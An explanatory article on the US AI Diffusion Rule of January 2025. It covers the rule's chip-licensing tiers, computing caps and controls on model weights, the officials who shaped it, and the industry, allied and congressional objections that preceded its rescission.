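# Who wrote and who rescinded the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

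## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that would have required licenses for the worldwide trade in advanced AI chips. It also set the first US controls on the weights of AI models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it. White House and Commerce Department officials produced the rule near the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Donald Trump's Commerce Department shelved it in May 2025, days before most of its requirements had to be met. Formal repeal was still pending after the department loosened its licensing policy for some chips bound for China in January 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*.

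The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which has legal force immediately and is open to public comment afterwards. Most federal agencies have to publish a proposal and hear objections before a rule binds anyone, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from that step. According to the official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. The deadline for both compliance and public comments was 15 May, though some security conditions for data centers had a later deadline of 15 January 2026.

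A few parts of the rule applied from the start. Exporters could use the new exemptions from licensing immediately, as BIS explained on its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The May deadline had no practical effect because on 13 May BIS began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers not to enforce it, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

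### The gap in the earlier controls

Under US export controls, BIS keeps a list of sensitive products and gives each an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the product's ECCN, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it needs one, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations often set a default for this review, with a "presumption of approval" for some destinations and a "presumption of denial" for others. Some shipments that would otherwise need a license can go without one if they meet the conditions of a license exception.

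The system also covers some goods made abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US export controls if certain US technology or software was used to make it. Taiwanese factories make most of the leading AI chips, so the chip controls would have little effect without this provision.

In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. A year later it extended the requirement to other countries of concern, and to companies anywhere with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS still often had no application to examine and no record of where the chips went, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Southeast Asia formally needed a license but most other buyers around it did not. In the rule's preamble, BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.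 A Chinese customer could also rent computing time in a data center abroad, because the controls applied to the hardware itself.

BIS had another reason to look beyond China. Its earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from hostile militaries. By 2025 it also worried that clusters large enough to train the most advanced models would be built in countries where someone might steal the weights or divert the hardware. The rule would have steered the largest clusters toward places BIS trusted and rationed chips elsewhere.

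### A chip order under the rule

Any order for a data-center AI chip would have begun with the same fact: the chip needed a license, whatever the destination. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), with the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and the bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. The worldwide requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that figure with 300 trillion such operations per second at 8 bits, since 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. Smaller chips counted too, from a TPP of 1,600, if they packed enough performance into each square millimeter. Chips that makers neither design nor market for data centers, such as gaming cards, could still go to most of the world without a license.

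The rule treated buyers differently depending on their country. BIS sorted countries into three groups, commonly called tiers. The top tier included the United States and 18 allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose these partners on the grounds that their governments had acted to prevent diversion and their companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The bottom tier included Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The existing strict rules for these countries stayed the same. The middle tier included every other country, such as Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

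The rule would have changed little for a buyer in Tokyo or Berlin. If the company and its ultimate parent were both based in the top tier, it could have received chips without a license after signing a certificate. The company would have promised not to pass the chips on outside its group, and not to rent them to outsiders for training a model large enough to fall under the new controls on model weights. The seller would have had to send the certificate to BIS only for buyers whose total reached 253 million TPP.

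The size of the order mattered most for a middle-tier buyer. BIS exempted orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year under an exception called Low Processing Performance. The buyer had to purchase directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that its total purchases from all suppliers would stay under the limit. The notice *New BIS License Type C75* set out a separate code for exporters to enter in the government's electronic filing system when they used the exception.

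Above that amount the buyer needed a license, and licensed chips counted against a national cap. BIS set the cap at a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027 for each middle-tier country, whatever its size. Applications had a presumption of approval up to the cap, and BIS would refuse any beyond it. A country's cap could rise by up to 100 percent if its government gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips, but no government was listed as having done so when the rule came out.

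Data-center operators could avoid the cap by becoming validated end users, which BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. The rule divided this status into two types. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau under a single approval. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

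Companies from the middle tier could also get national status, one country at a time. Each holder got an allowance that grew each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. These chips did not count toward the national cap, and several holders could operate in the same country, each with a full allowance. So in practice the cap limited buyers BIS had not vetted. BIS set the allowances to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

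Either status came with many conditions. Operators had to cut their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from suppliers in China and other arms-embargoed countries, stay free of ties to those countries' militaries and intelligence services, and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security standard, have no windows in the core server areas, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Applicants for national status also had to show that they could verify their chips had not left the country; BIS suggested doing this by timing signals to nearby secure servers. The rule is unclear about whether these applicants' governments needed a formal arrangement with Washington. One paragraph of the conditions requires it, but the section on applications provides only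 that the US side may seek assurances.

### The limits in chips

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the national cap of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, close to the rating of Nvidia's H100. Dividing the rule's limits by 15,800 gives the following approximate chip counts.

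| Limit for the middle tier | TPP | H100-class chips, about |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025–2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap with full government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
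| The same, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

This example follows three buyers in a middle-tier country. The first wants 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP. The order fits the small-order exception, so it needs no license. The buyer signs the certificate, and the exporter notifies BIS before shipping, as required for any consignment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 chips) or more. The purchase doesn't count toward the national cap because BIS counted only licensed chips.

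An order for 20,000 chips, or 316 million TPP, needs a license. The exporter must attach the actual purchase order, which stops buyers from reserving room they may never use, and generally has a year to ship. Approval is likely if the country has room, but this order uses 40 percent of everything the country may license through 2027. A second order of the same size would leave room for only 10,000 more chips. A company planning to grow would do better to seek national validated status, which allowed twice as many chips as this order even in the first quarter of 2025.

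An ordinary license would be out of the question for an order of 100,000 chips, or 1.58 billion TPP. The order is double the standard cap, and even a country with full assurances would have to give its whole three-year quota to one customer. The buyer would need national validated status, which would allow it to install 60,000 chips by the end of June 2025 and 80,000 by the end of September. The allowance would pass 100,000 only in the last quarter of the year, by about 160 chips. Alternatively, the buyer could rent from an American or allied cloud company with universal status. To place 100,000 chips in a single middle-tier country under the 7 percent limit, that company would need a fleet equal to more than 1.4 million H100s worldwide.

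The rule capped computing power, so all these chip counts would have fallen as hardware improved. With a chip twice as powerful as the H100, the national cap would have been 25,000 chips.

### The control on model weights

Model weights are easier to move in secret than chips, because anyone with a copy can send them across the world in moments. BIS therefore created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a license, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the top tier.

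The threshold uses training compute as a proxy for capability. BIS called this proxy reasonable and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. Its technical note explains that training a simple network takes about six operations per weight for each piece of data, two to run the model forward and four to adjust it. A model with N weights trained on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations, and one with a trillion weights reaches the threshold at nearly 17 trillion pieces of data. A developer who used another company's closed model to generate more than a tenth of the training data might also have to count the operations that went into that model.

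The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A closed model was also exempt if it was trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model, because BIS reasoned that there would be little reason to steal it. As open models improved, the effective threshold would have risen. Someone who trained an open model further stayed exempt up to a limit. The preamble sets that limit at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> additional operations, but the control list, which is the binding text, sets it at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both allow 25 percent of the training total instead if that is higher.

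A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained outside the United States on chips subject to US controls. Companies from the top tier had a broad exception. They could keep their weights in allied countries without a license, and could do the same in middle-tier countries if the facility met the security conditions due in January 2026. These conditions included storing the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave them, so that a thief could not copy a whole model over an ordinary connection. Customers abroad, including those in middle-tier countries, could still use even the most advanced American models over the internet, because the weights stayed where they were.

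## Who wrote the rule at the White House and the Commerce Department

BIS is the official author of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the people who drafted its text are not publicly known. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan presented it to the press and defended it in their own names. Among named officials below them, Michael Horowitz of the Defense Department has the clearest link to the rule. He worked on it, according to the news magazine The Wire China. Most of the evidence about the White House staff who usually get credit for the rule concerns earlier chip controls.

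### From policy to regulation

Major export controls of the Biden years took shape at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy across departments under the national security adviser. The NSC decided each rule's aim with the departments concerned. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then wrote the regulation, including its thresholds, definitions and exceptions. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy reviewed the draft, and Commerce issued the rule. Commerce could therefore issue a rule containing provisions it had argued against.

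Tarun Chhabra led the NSC's work on technology. In a September 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that his team's job had been to make proposals, which officials then weighed against trade and diplomatic interests. Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, described Sunday afternoon phone calls with Raimondo and Sullivan about a single technical parameter, but didn't say which rule the calls were about. He was speaking on 14 January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The CSIS transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, misprints the year as 2024.

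Sullivan gave the only official account of how long the rule took. He told reporters that agencies met many times over eight months to craft it and took account of industry's views each time, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. That puts the start around May 2024. BIS published one piece of the design in October 2024, when it opened validated end user status to data centers.

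Critics, by contrast, thought the rule was rushed. While it was still unpublished, Grant described a "rushed interagency process" in *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule*, an article for the Lexington Institute think tank. The Wire China also says that officials rushed the rule out. Both this view and the account of a long process could be right, since officials can hold policy meetings for eight months and still write the text in a hurry. The preamble and the control list differ on how far a developer could retrain an open model, which looks like a drafting slip, but this is weak evidence about the process as a whole.

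### The Commerce Department

Raimondo was politically responsible for the rule because she headed the department that issued it. She said Commerce had "taken pains" to consult industry and members of Congress before publishing it. Industry groups said they had no meaningful say.

Estevez ran BIS, the agency that wrote the regulation. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department before Raimondo recruited him, and he took over BIS in April 2022. At CSIS he acknowledged that his agency at first knew little about the products it regulated and that hardly anyone on his team had ever made a semiconductor. BIS set the wrong performance threshold in its October 2022 controls and corrected it a year later, after learning from chip companies, from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and from the new Commerce office that subsidizes chip factories. Estevez also said that his budget had been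 roughly flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office on technology supply chains, while rules had grown from about 30 pages to 250.

Thea Kendler was assistant secretary for export administration, the BIS post responsible for export rules and licensing. Kendler signed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) notice that announced a public briefing on the rule. But the bureau's launch statement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), quotes Matthew Borman as acting assistant secretary on 13 January, so the post was evidently changing hands that week. Kendler's signature on the notice doesn't show who signed the rule. A signature on a federal regulation identifies the official with authority to issue it, who need not have written any of it. Speaking about chip controls in general, Kendler later told The Wire China that deciding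 what to control was "a fraught process" because the information kept changing.

The published rule lists four BIS employees who could answer questions from the public, three of them on technical categories. They presumably knew the text well, but being listed as contacts does not show that they drafted it.

### The White House staff and their earlier work

The White House group had worked out a theory of chip controls before taking office. In September 2025, The Wire China traced the ideas to two institutions outside the executive branch, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of whom spoke anonymously. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to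 China. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress whose 2021 report recommended export controls on China.

Their argument rested on China's dependence on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and the machines that make them, and on the presence of US technology throughout the supply chain. In 2020, the first Trump administration had used a foreign direct product rule against the Chinese telecom company Huawei, showing that such a rule could stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to a Chinese customer. McGuire told the magazine that the group saw both this chokepoint and a proven legal tool for using it.

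By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, among a group of recruits working across the NSC and the White House science office. Officials had told them as early as the presidential transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. Sullivan backed the plan, which grew to cover AI chips. Biden wanted the controls kept narrow, and Sullivan called the approach a "small yard, high fence". Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the resulting October 2022 policy who secured the cooperation of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A former Commerce official said Chhabra's side had stretched the existing legal framework as far as it would go.

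This is good evidence about 2022 because it comes from several people, including one from a department that had its own disagreements with the White House. It doesn't show that Chhabra drafted the January 2025 rule. He probably played a major part in it, since he was deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, and the magazine credits the NSC's technology directorate with a key role in the Biden-era controls. But in his long ChinaTalk interview, he doesn't describe how the diffusion rule came about.

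There is less evidence that Buchanan, Khan and McGuire helped write the rule. According to the transcript of a December 2024 think-tank event in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan was then White House special advisor for AI and had earlier been a director for technology and national security. Judging only from that title, he would normally have had a view on a rule of this size. The Wire China says that Khan helped design "the Biden controls", without specifying which ones, and that McGuire was in the administration, but it doesn't connect him to this rule.

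The CSET background also explains only part of the rule's design. The think-tank reports were about keeping technology from China, so they account for the foreign direct product rule and the focus on chips better than for national caps or a limit on how much computing power an American cloud company may put in Brazil. Those parts have a more recent source. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the rule to the export controls of 2023. A later Carnegie article, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), explains that the 2023 controls covered the Middle East and Central Asia partly because of fears that chips would leak to China. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia, and case-by-case diplomacy was slow. US officials needed months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached a wider agreement with the United Arab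 Emirates. A worldwide system with fixed quotas would have dealt with both problems, though no official has publicly given that as the reason.

### Disagreements between Commerce and the White House

The best-documented dispute was over sales to China in 2023. After the first controls, Nvidia had designed a modified chip, the A800, that fell just within the limits. Four former officials told The Wire China that officials argued for months over where to set the new threshold. According to one unnamed person, Commerce, under Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The other three departments and the White House rejected the idea, and the October 2023 rule banned the A800. Raimondo did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

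Raimondo supported other parts of the 2023 tightening, including its extension to more countries, a policy that led to the diffusion rule. She also pressed Japan and the Netherlands hard to match the American controls, so the dispute wasn't simply between a lenient Commerce Department and a strict White House.

There is no comparable account of a fight over the diffusion rule. Raimondo had said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", and some observers took this as doubt about the whole policy. When asked about the remark at CSIS, Estevez said she had meant that investing in American chipmaking was important, and that BIS had no stronger advocate for its budget than Raimondo. He was defending his boss, so his interpretation should be treated with some caution. But the remark was about China, so it is weak evidence of what Raimondo thought of quotas for Poland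 or India.

### The authors' own case

Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* quotes Sullivan arguing at the launch that the United States had a duty to keep its lead in AI and to spread the benefits of American AI abroad, including through data centers that run applications. The rule was meant to do both by keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States or close allies, while still letting other countries get enough chips to run AI services. Swanson (2025), in *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread*, reports that he compared AI with chips and batteries, industries that the country had let move offshore and then paid hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back. Sullivan also said that the rule would make smuggling and remote access harder for America's rivals and reward partner countries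 for using trusted vendors.

Raimondo defended the rule more cautiously, calling the task very hard and conceding that no rule is perfect. She said this one balanced protecting the most advanced technology with sharing its benefits with partners.

Estevez gave the fullest military argument. He said at CSIS that AI could improve command and control, targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons, and that the next generation of models would help with cyberattacks and biological development. He worried that someone would steal a model's weights from a data center abroad, and that adversaries would use models hosted elsewhere for work in their own countries. Ordinary commerce could continue, since a bank building its own server farm, for example, would fall within the small-order exception.

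He expected Chinese engineers to find ways around the controls, and said the purpose was to slow China down while American companies kept innovating. He also said his legal authority covered national security and did not allow him to stifle economic competitors, though he admitted that the two overlap. Sullivan's comparison with batteries is hard to reconcile with that limit, because it is at least partly an argument about where a valuable industry should be located. The rule's supporters could answer that whoever hosts the largest clusters also controls a military asset, though critics could reply that almost any industry can be described that way.

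According to the Carnegie Endowment's later article, the rule was also meant to provide leverage over governments that wanted more chips, in addition to its aims of control and promotion. Estevez mentioned government-to-government agreements as one of several routes to chips, but at the launch the officials talked far more about protection and trade than about bargaining power.

Since leaving office, the officials have mostly defended chip controls in general. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". Khan warned that unlimited sales to China of a weakened version of Nvidia's B300 chip would amount to giving up the policy, since Chinese companies could buy more of them. Chhabra, by then head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, argued that American chips shouldn't power Chinese data centers.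 None of these arguments depends on the diffusion rule's tiers or caps. Horowitz addressed the rule's central difficulty more directly, telling the magazine that having more American technology abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but that tighter restrictions leave markets that Chinese companies could fill.

### Why it came out in the last week

Officials gave two reasons for not leaving the rule to the next administration. First, a senior official put the American lead over China in AI models at six to 18 months and said that "every minute counts". Second, the official said that if the government waited, China and others would stockpile chips, as Huawei had done before strict controls cut it off. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* reports that the official also expected China to set up remote computing facilities in third countries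 if Trump's team froze the rule.

The stockpiling argument is hard to reconcile with the rule's timetable. Once the rule was published in January, every buyer could see what was coming, and buyers in countries that had not previously needed licenses had four months to stock up. Publishing the rule did at least set an end date for that period, which leaving it in draft would not have done.

Estevez gave a more bureaucratic explanation. BIS had several rules nearly finished, and he wanted to issue them before his successor took over because, he said, new officials can lose months learning whom to ask and how to issue a regulation. He released one or two a day that week, including one on Chinese and Russian components in connected cars. He thought most of the rules had support from both parties. He called the diffusion rule "massive" and said the new team would have plenty of time to adjust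 it.

The rule allowed 120 days for comments and compliance. In the preamble, BIS explained that a worldwide requirement on a fast-moving industry called for transparency and predictability, so companies should have a chance to study the rule and respond before they had to obey it. Raimondo called the comment period "extraordinary", according to Defense One (2025), and said she fully expected the next administration to make changes after hearing from industry and partner countries. Comment periods on proposed rules often last one or two months but can run past six for complex ones, according to The Washington Times (2025), so 120 days was long but not unheard of. Horowitz, by then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Breaking Defense that he understood officials had lengthened the period because of industry's concerns. He had served in the administration, but his phrasing suggests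 he had heard this secondhand.

Despite the delay, companies would have to comply with the rule on 15 May unless the Trump administration acted first. Biden's officials thus gave their successors a deadline and made their own policy the default.

It is unclear how much they discussed the rule with those successors. Swanson reports that officials on the press call said they had been consulting the incoming administration about the rules, but Export Compliance Daily reports that officials declined to say whether they had spoken to it. Two days after the call, Estevez said he had not personally talked to the official transition team, though he had talked to people he expected to hold important posts. Trump's representatives at Commerce were meeting career staff, and Raimondo had spoken several times with Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice to succeed her. Estevez did not say whether the diffusion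 rule had come up.

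## Who opposed the rule and who defended it

Chip and cloud companies led the opposition to the AI Diffusion Rule, joined by Republican members of Congress and some governments in the middle tier. The defenders were mainly think tanks and one large AI developer, Anthropic. Most defenders also wanted changes, so much of the argument was about whether to revise the rule or withdraw it.

### Secrecy and consultation

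The dispute started while the rule was still a draft. Glueck (2024), an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, was an early critic. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, published on 19 December 2024, he called the plan a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s scheme to give the government a way into encrypted phone calls.

The next day, five trade associations wrote to Sullivan and to Jeffrey Zients, the White House chief of staff. They were TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). In the letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (SIIA, 2024), they objected that BIS was about to issue a binding rule without meaningful consultation. They had also heard that officials had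 classed the rule as not economically significant, although the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold for a significant regulation.

The associations only copied Raimondo on their letter, so they evidently thought the White House would decide. In a letter to Biden on 13 January (NFTC, 2025), business groups named the NSC and BIS together as the rule's planners. Outsiders to the process wrote both letters, but their accounts fit the usual division of work between the NSC and BIS.

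Ned Finkle, vice president of government affairs at Nvidia, called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages, "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". BIS acted within its legal powers. Companies had seen a leaked draft, but this did not amount to consultation.

Sullivan answered that agencies had listened to industry throughout. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND offered a different defense in a podcast two days after the launch (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*). They thought the rule made policy more open. Until then the government had negotiated the terms of large chip sales to the Gulf in private, one license at a time, and now any buyer could read the conditions. This is a good argument about how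 officials would have applied the rule, but it doesn't answer the complaint about how they wrote it.

Industry's protests may still have changed the text. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 5 January 2025) described a draft that gave companies 60 days before it took effect. The published rule gave them 120 days, which supports Horowitz's secondhand account that industry had won the extra time.

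### Chinese chips as an alternative

The main commercial objection was that countries facing a cap would buy from China instead. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* compares the danger to the quick rise of Chinese suppliers in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to rethink the rule in a comment submitted on 15 April. It argued that caps would push customers toward foreign suppliers, even those with worse technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

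Glueck claimed that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 percent. He gave no calculation, and the figure is hard to believe. Barath Harithas's CSIS paper *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than 75 percent of AI data-center capacity was already in the United States and the other top-tier countries.

Defenders replied that China didn't have the chips to sell. Harithas, who had many criticisms of the rule, agreed about the near term. He cited SemiAnalysis projections that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025, while American AI labs and cloud companies would have 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. He also put the 910B's speed at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. He expected China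 to use most of its output at home.

Heim looked for signs of Chinese AI chip exports and found very few. Of the about 800 AI models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, roughly 250 had known hardware, and only two of those had used Huawei's Ascend chips. One of Heim's colleagues had surveyed data centers worldwide and found few with Chinese AI chips. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that only about a fifth of Huawei's 910B chips came out of the factory without defects.

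Nvidia and Microsoft gave no production estimates in their public statements. In February, Glueck (2025) conceded in *America Last* that Chinese chips might be inferior "for now" but argued that buyers could make up for it by using more of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a strong model that it had reportedly trained on weaker chips. Glueck also expected customers shut out by the caps to finance Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing would not have to subsidize them.

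His argument is about later years, so the 2025 projections can't settle it. Harithas thought the gap might narrow over time, but he worried more about a "third way", in which middle-tier countries jointly developed modest chips and ran open models, many of them Chinese. Egan doubted that anyone would pay for such a project. She pointed to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had talked for eight or nine years about depending less on China but had achieved little.

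### Allies in the middle tier

The rule divided the European Union, putting ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. Members of the European Parliament objected that this threatened the single market and the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, issued on the day of the rule's launch, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that every member state should be able to buy American chips without limits.

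Poland objected more to its status and the difficulty of planning than to any immediate shortage. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy digital minister, expected the country to use less than 10 percent of its chip import limit that year, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). He feared that arbitrary American decisions would make longer-term planning difficult. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reports that the Polish embassy asked Washington for an explanation. Standerski told reporters in March that Biden's officials had been unable to give a specific reason for placing Poland in the middle tier, Erling reported for Reuters. By then his superior, Krzysztof Gawkowski, had raised the issue with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris.

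Poland may have come close to the top tier. Glueck wrote that the leaked draft had 20 favored countries, including Poland and Switzerland, but that both had been dropped by the time BIS published the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the top tier left out more than 20 NATO allies. The number was actually 19, since 13 of the 32 members were included, but the association was right that many allies were missing.

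Harithas suggested that BIS had applied an unofficial second test, requiring loyal allies to also have export controls strict enough to stop chips from leaking to China. This would explain why some close partners missed out, but BIS never published country scores that would let anyone check.

Heim replied that the limits would make no practical difference to most countries, which had never planned clusters of 100,000 chips. Some countries would have gained. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a license for every shipment since 2023, and the rule would have let their companies make small purchases without one.

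Egan agreed about the practical effects but thought it mattered that Washington was insulting sovereign countries by openly telling them it would determine the future of AI. Harithas similarly said that telling countries they may not try to lead in AI is different from telling them they were never likely to. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned that making countries choose between the United States and China could strengthen China, according to TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*. Even Heim thought the top tier was too rigid and wanted BIS to publish conditions for joining it.

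### Complexity and enforcement

Glueck's most detailed complaint was about the limits on cloud companies with universal validated status, which he called the "50/25/7 percent" rule. A company could place up to 25 percent of its computing power outside the top tier, with no more than 7 percent in any one country. Dividing 25 by 7 gives about 3.6, and Glueck concluded that the rule had in effect reduced the middle tier to three and a half countries. But a company could instead have put 1 percent of its computing power in each of 25 countries, and buyers had other ways to get chips.

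Two of Glueck's other objections were stronger. The first was that the limits were percentages of a company's total computing power, so a provider that installed more chips in the United States, even for gaming, could also send more abroad, although this would not change the danger posed by a cluster in Brazil. He also argued that no data center abroad could meet the FedRAMP High security standard, because it requires a location under US jurisdiction. Heim thought the big cloud companies already met most of the security conditions. BIS clearly intended to approve foreign sites, so it presumably did not mean to enforce the location requirement, but it left companies to infer this.

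The Semiconductor Industry Association asked why BIS had created new country tiers when export regulations already sorted countries into groups. It also warned that a separate rule on chip factories might cause BIS to count the same wafers and chips against the caps several times as they moved between countries during production. In their December letter, the five associations had argued that exporters would need their competitors' sales figures to know how much of a country's cap remained. This argument was weaker against the published rule because BIS would see every license application and could keep the count itself.

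Both sides agreed that BIS was short of resources. Egan noted its reputation for chronic underfunding and called enforcement one of the two things to watch. Anthropic and Microsoft both asked for more money or staff for the work. The Trump administration instead cut the bureau's budget for that fiscal year by 10.5 percent, according to Export Compliance Daily.

### What the companies stood to lose

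Nvidia had the simplest reason to oppose the rule, since every cap limited how many chips it could sell. Finkle argued that the rule would do nothing for security and would restrict technology already common in gaming computers. The claim about gaming computers was misleading, because the rule largely exempted gaming chips.

In January, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could "comply fully" with the security standards and still serve customers worldwide, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biden administration announces new AI chip export controls* (2025). Heim thought the rule was a very good deal for the largest American cloud companies, which could build almost anywhere, while smaller rivals would struggle to meet the conditions. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) expressed a similar view in the headline of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, which included the phrases "Microsoft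 Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears".

Smith had earlier said Microsoft could follow the rule, but the company still wanted major changes. By late February it was asking the Trump administration to abolish the quantity caps and stop placing allies in the second tier, while keeping the security standards and the restrictions on how customers could use AI. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, and its customers in second-tier countries were worried about future supply. The requirements it wanted to keep were also the ones the biggest providers could meet most easily.

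Oracle had more to lose. Harithas calculated that its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably put the company over the 7 percent limit. Malaysia's data-center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and he expected the rule to hurt Malaysia more than any other country. Glueck asked the government to withdraw the rule and start again with a public proposal. He still supported keeping advanced chips from China and controlling the development of the most powerful models.

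Heim also thought companies protested so much because they had a real chance of getting the policy changed. They had opposed earlier chip controls too, but this time someone had leaked the draft and a new administration was about to take over.

### Republicans in Congress

The Republican lawmakers who wrote to Howard Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, accepted strict controls on China but objected to limits on other countries. Republicans who wanted to be tough on China had seemed likely to support the rule. Egan thought it suited Trump's "America First" agenda, and Harithas predicted that the new administration would probably keep and expand it.

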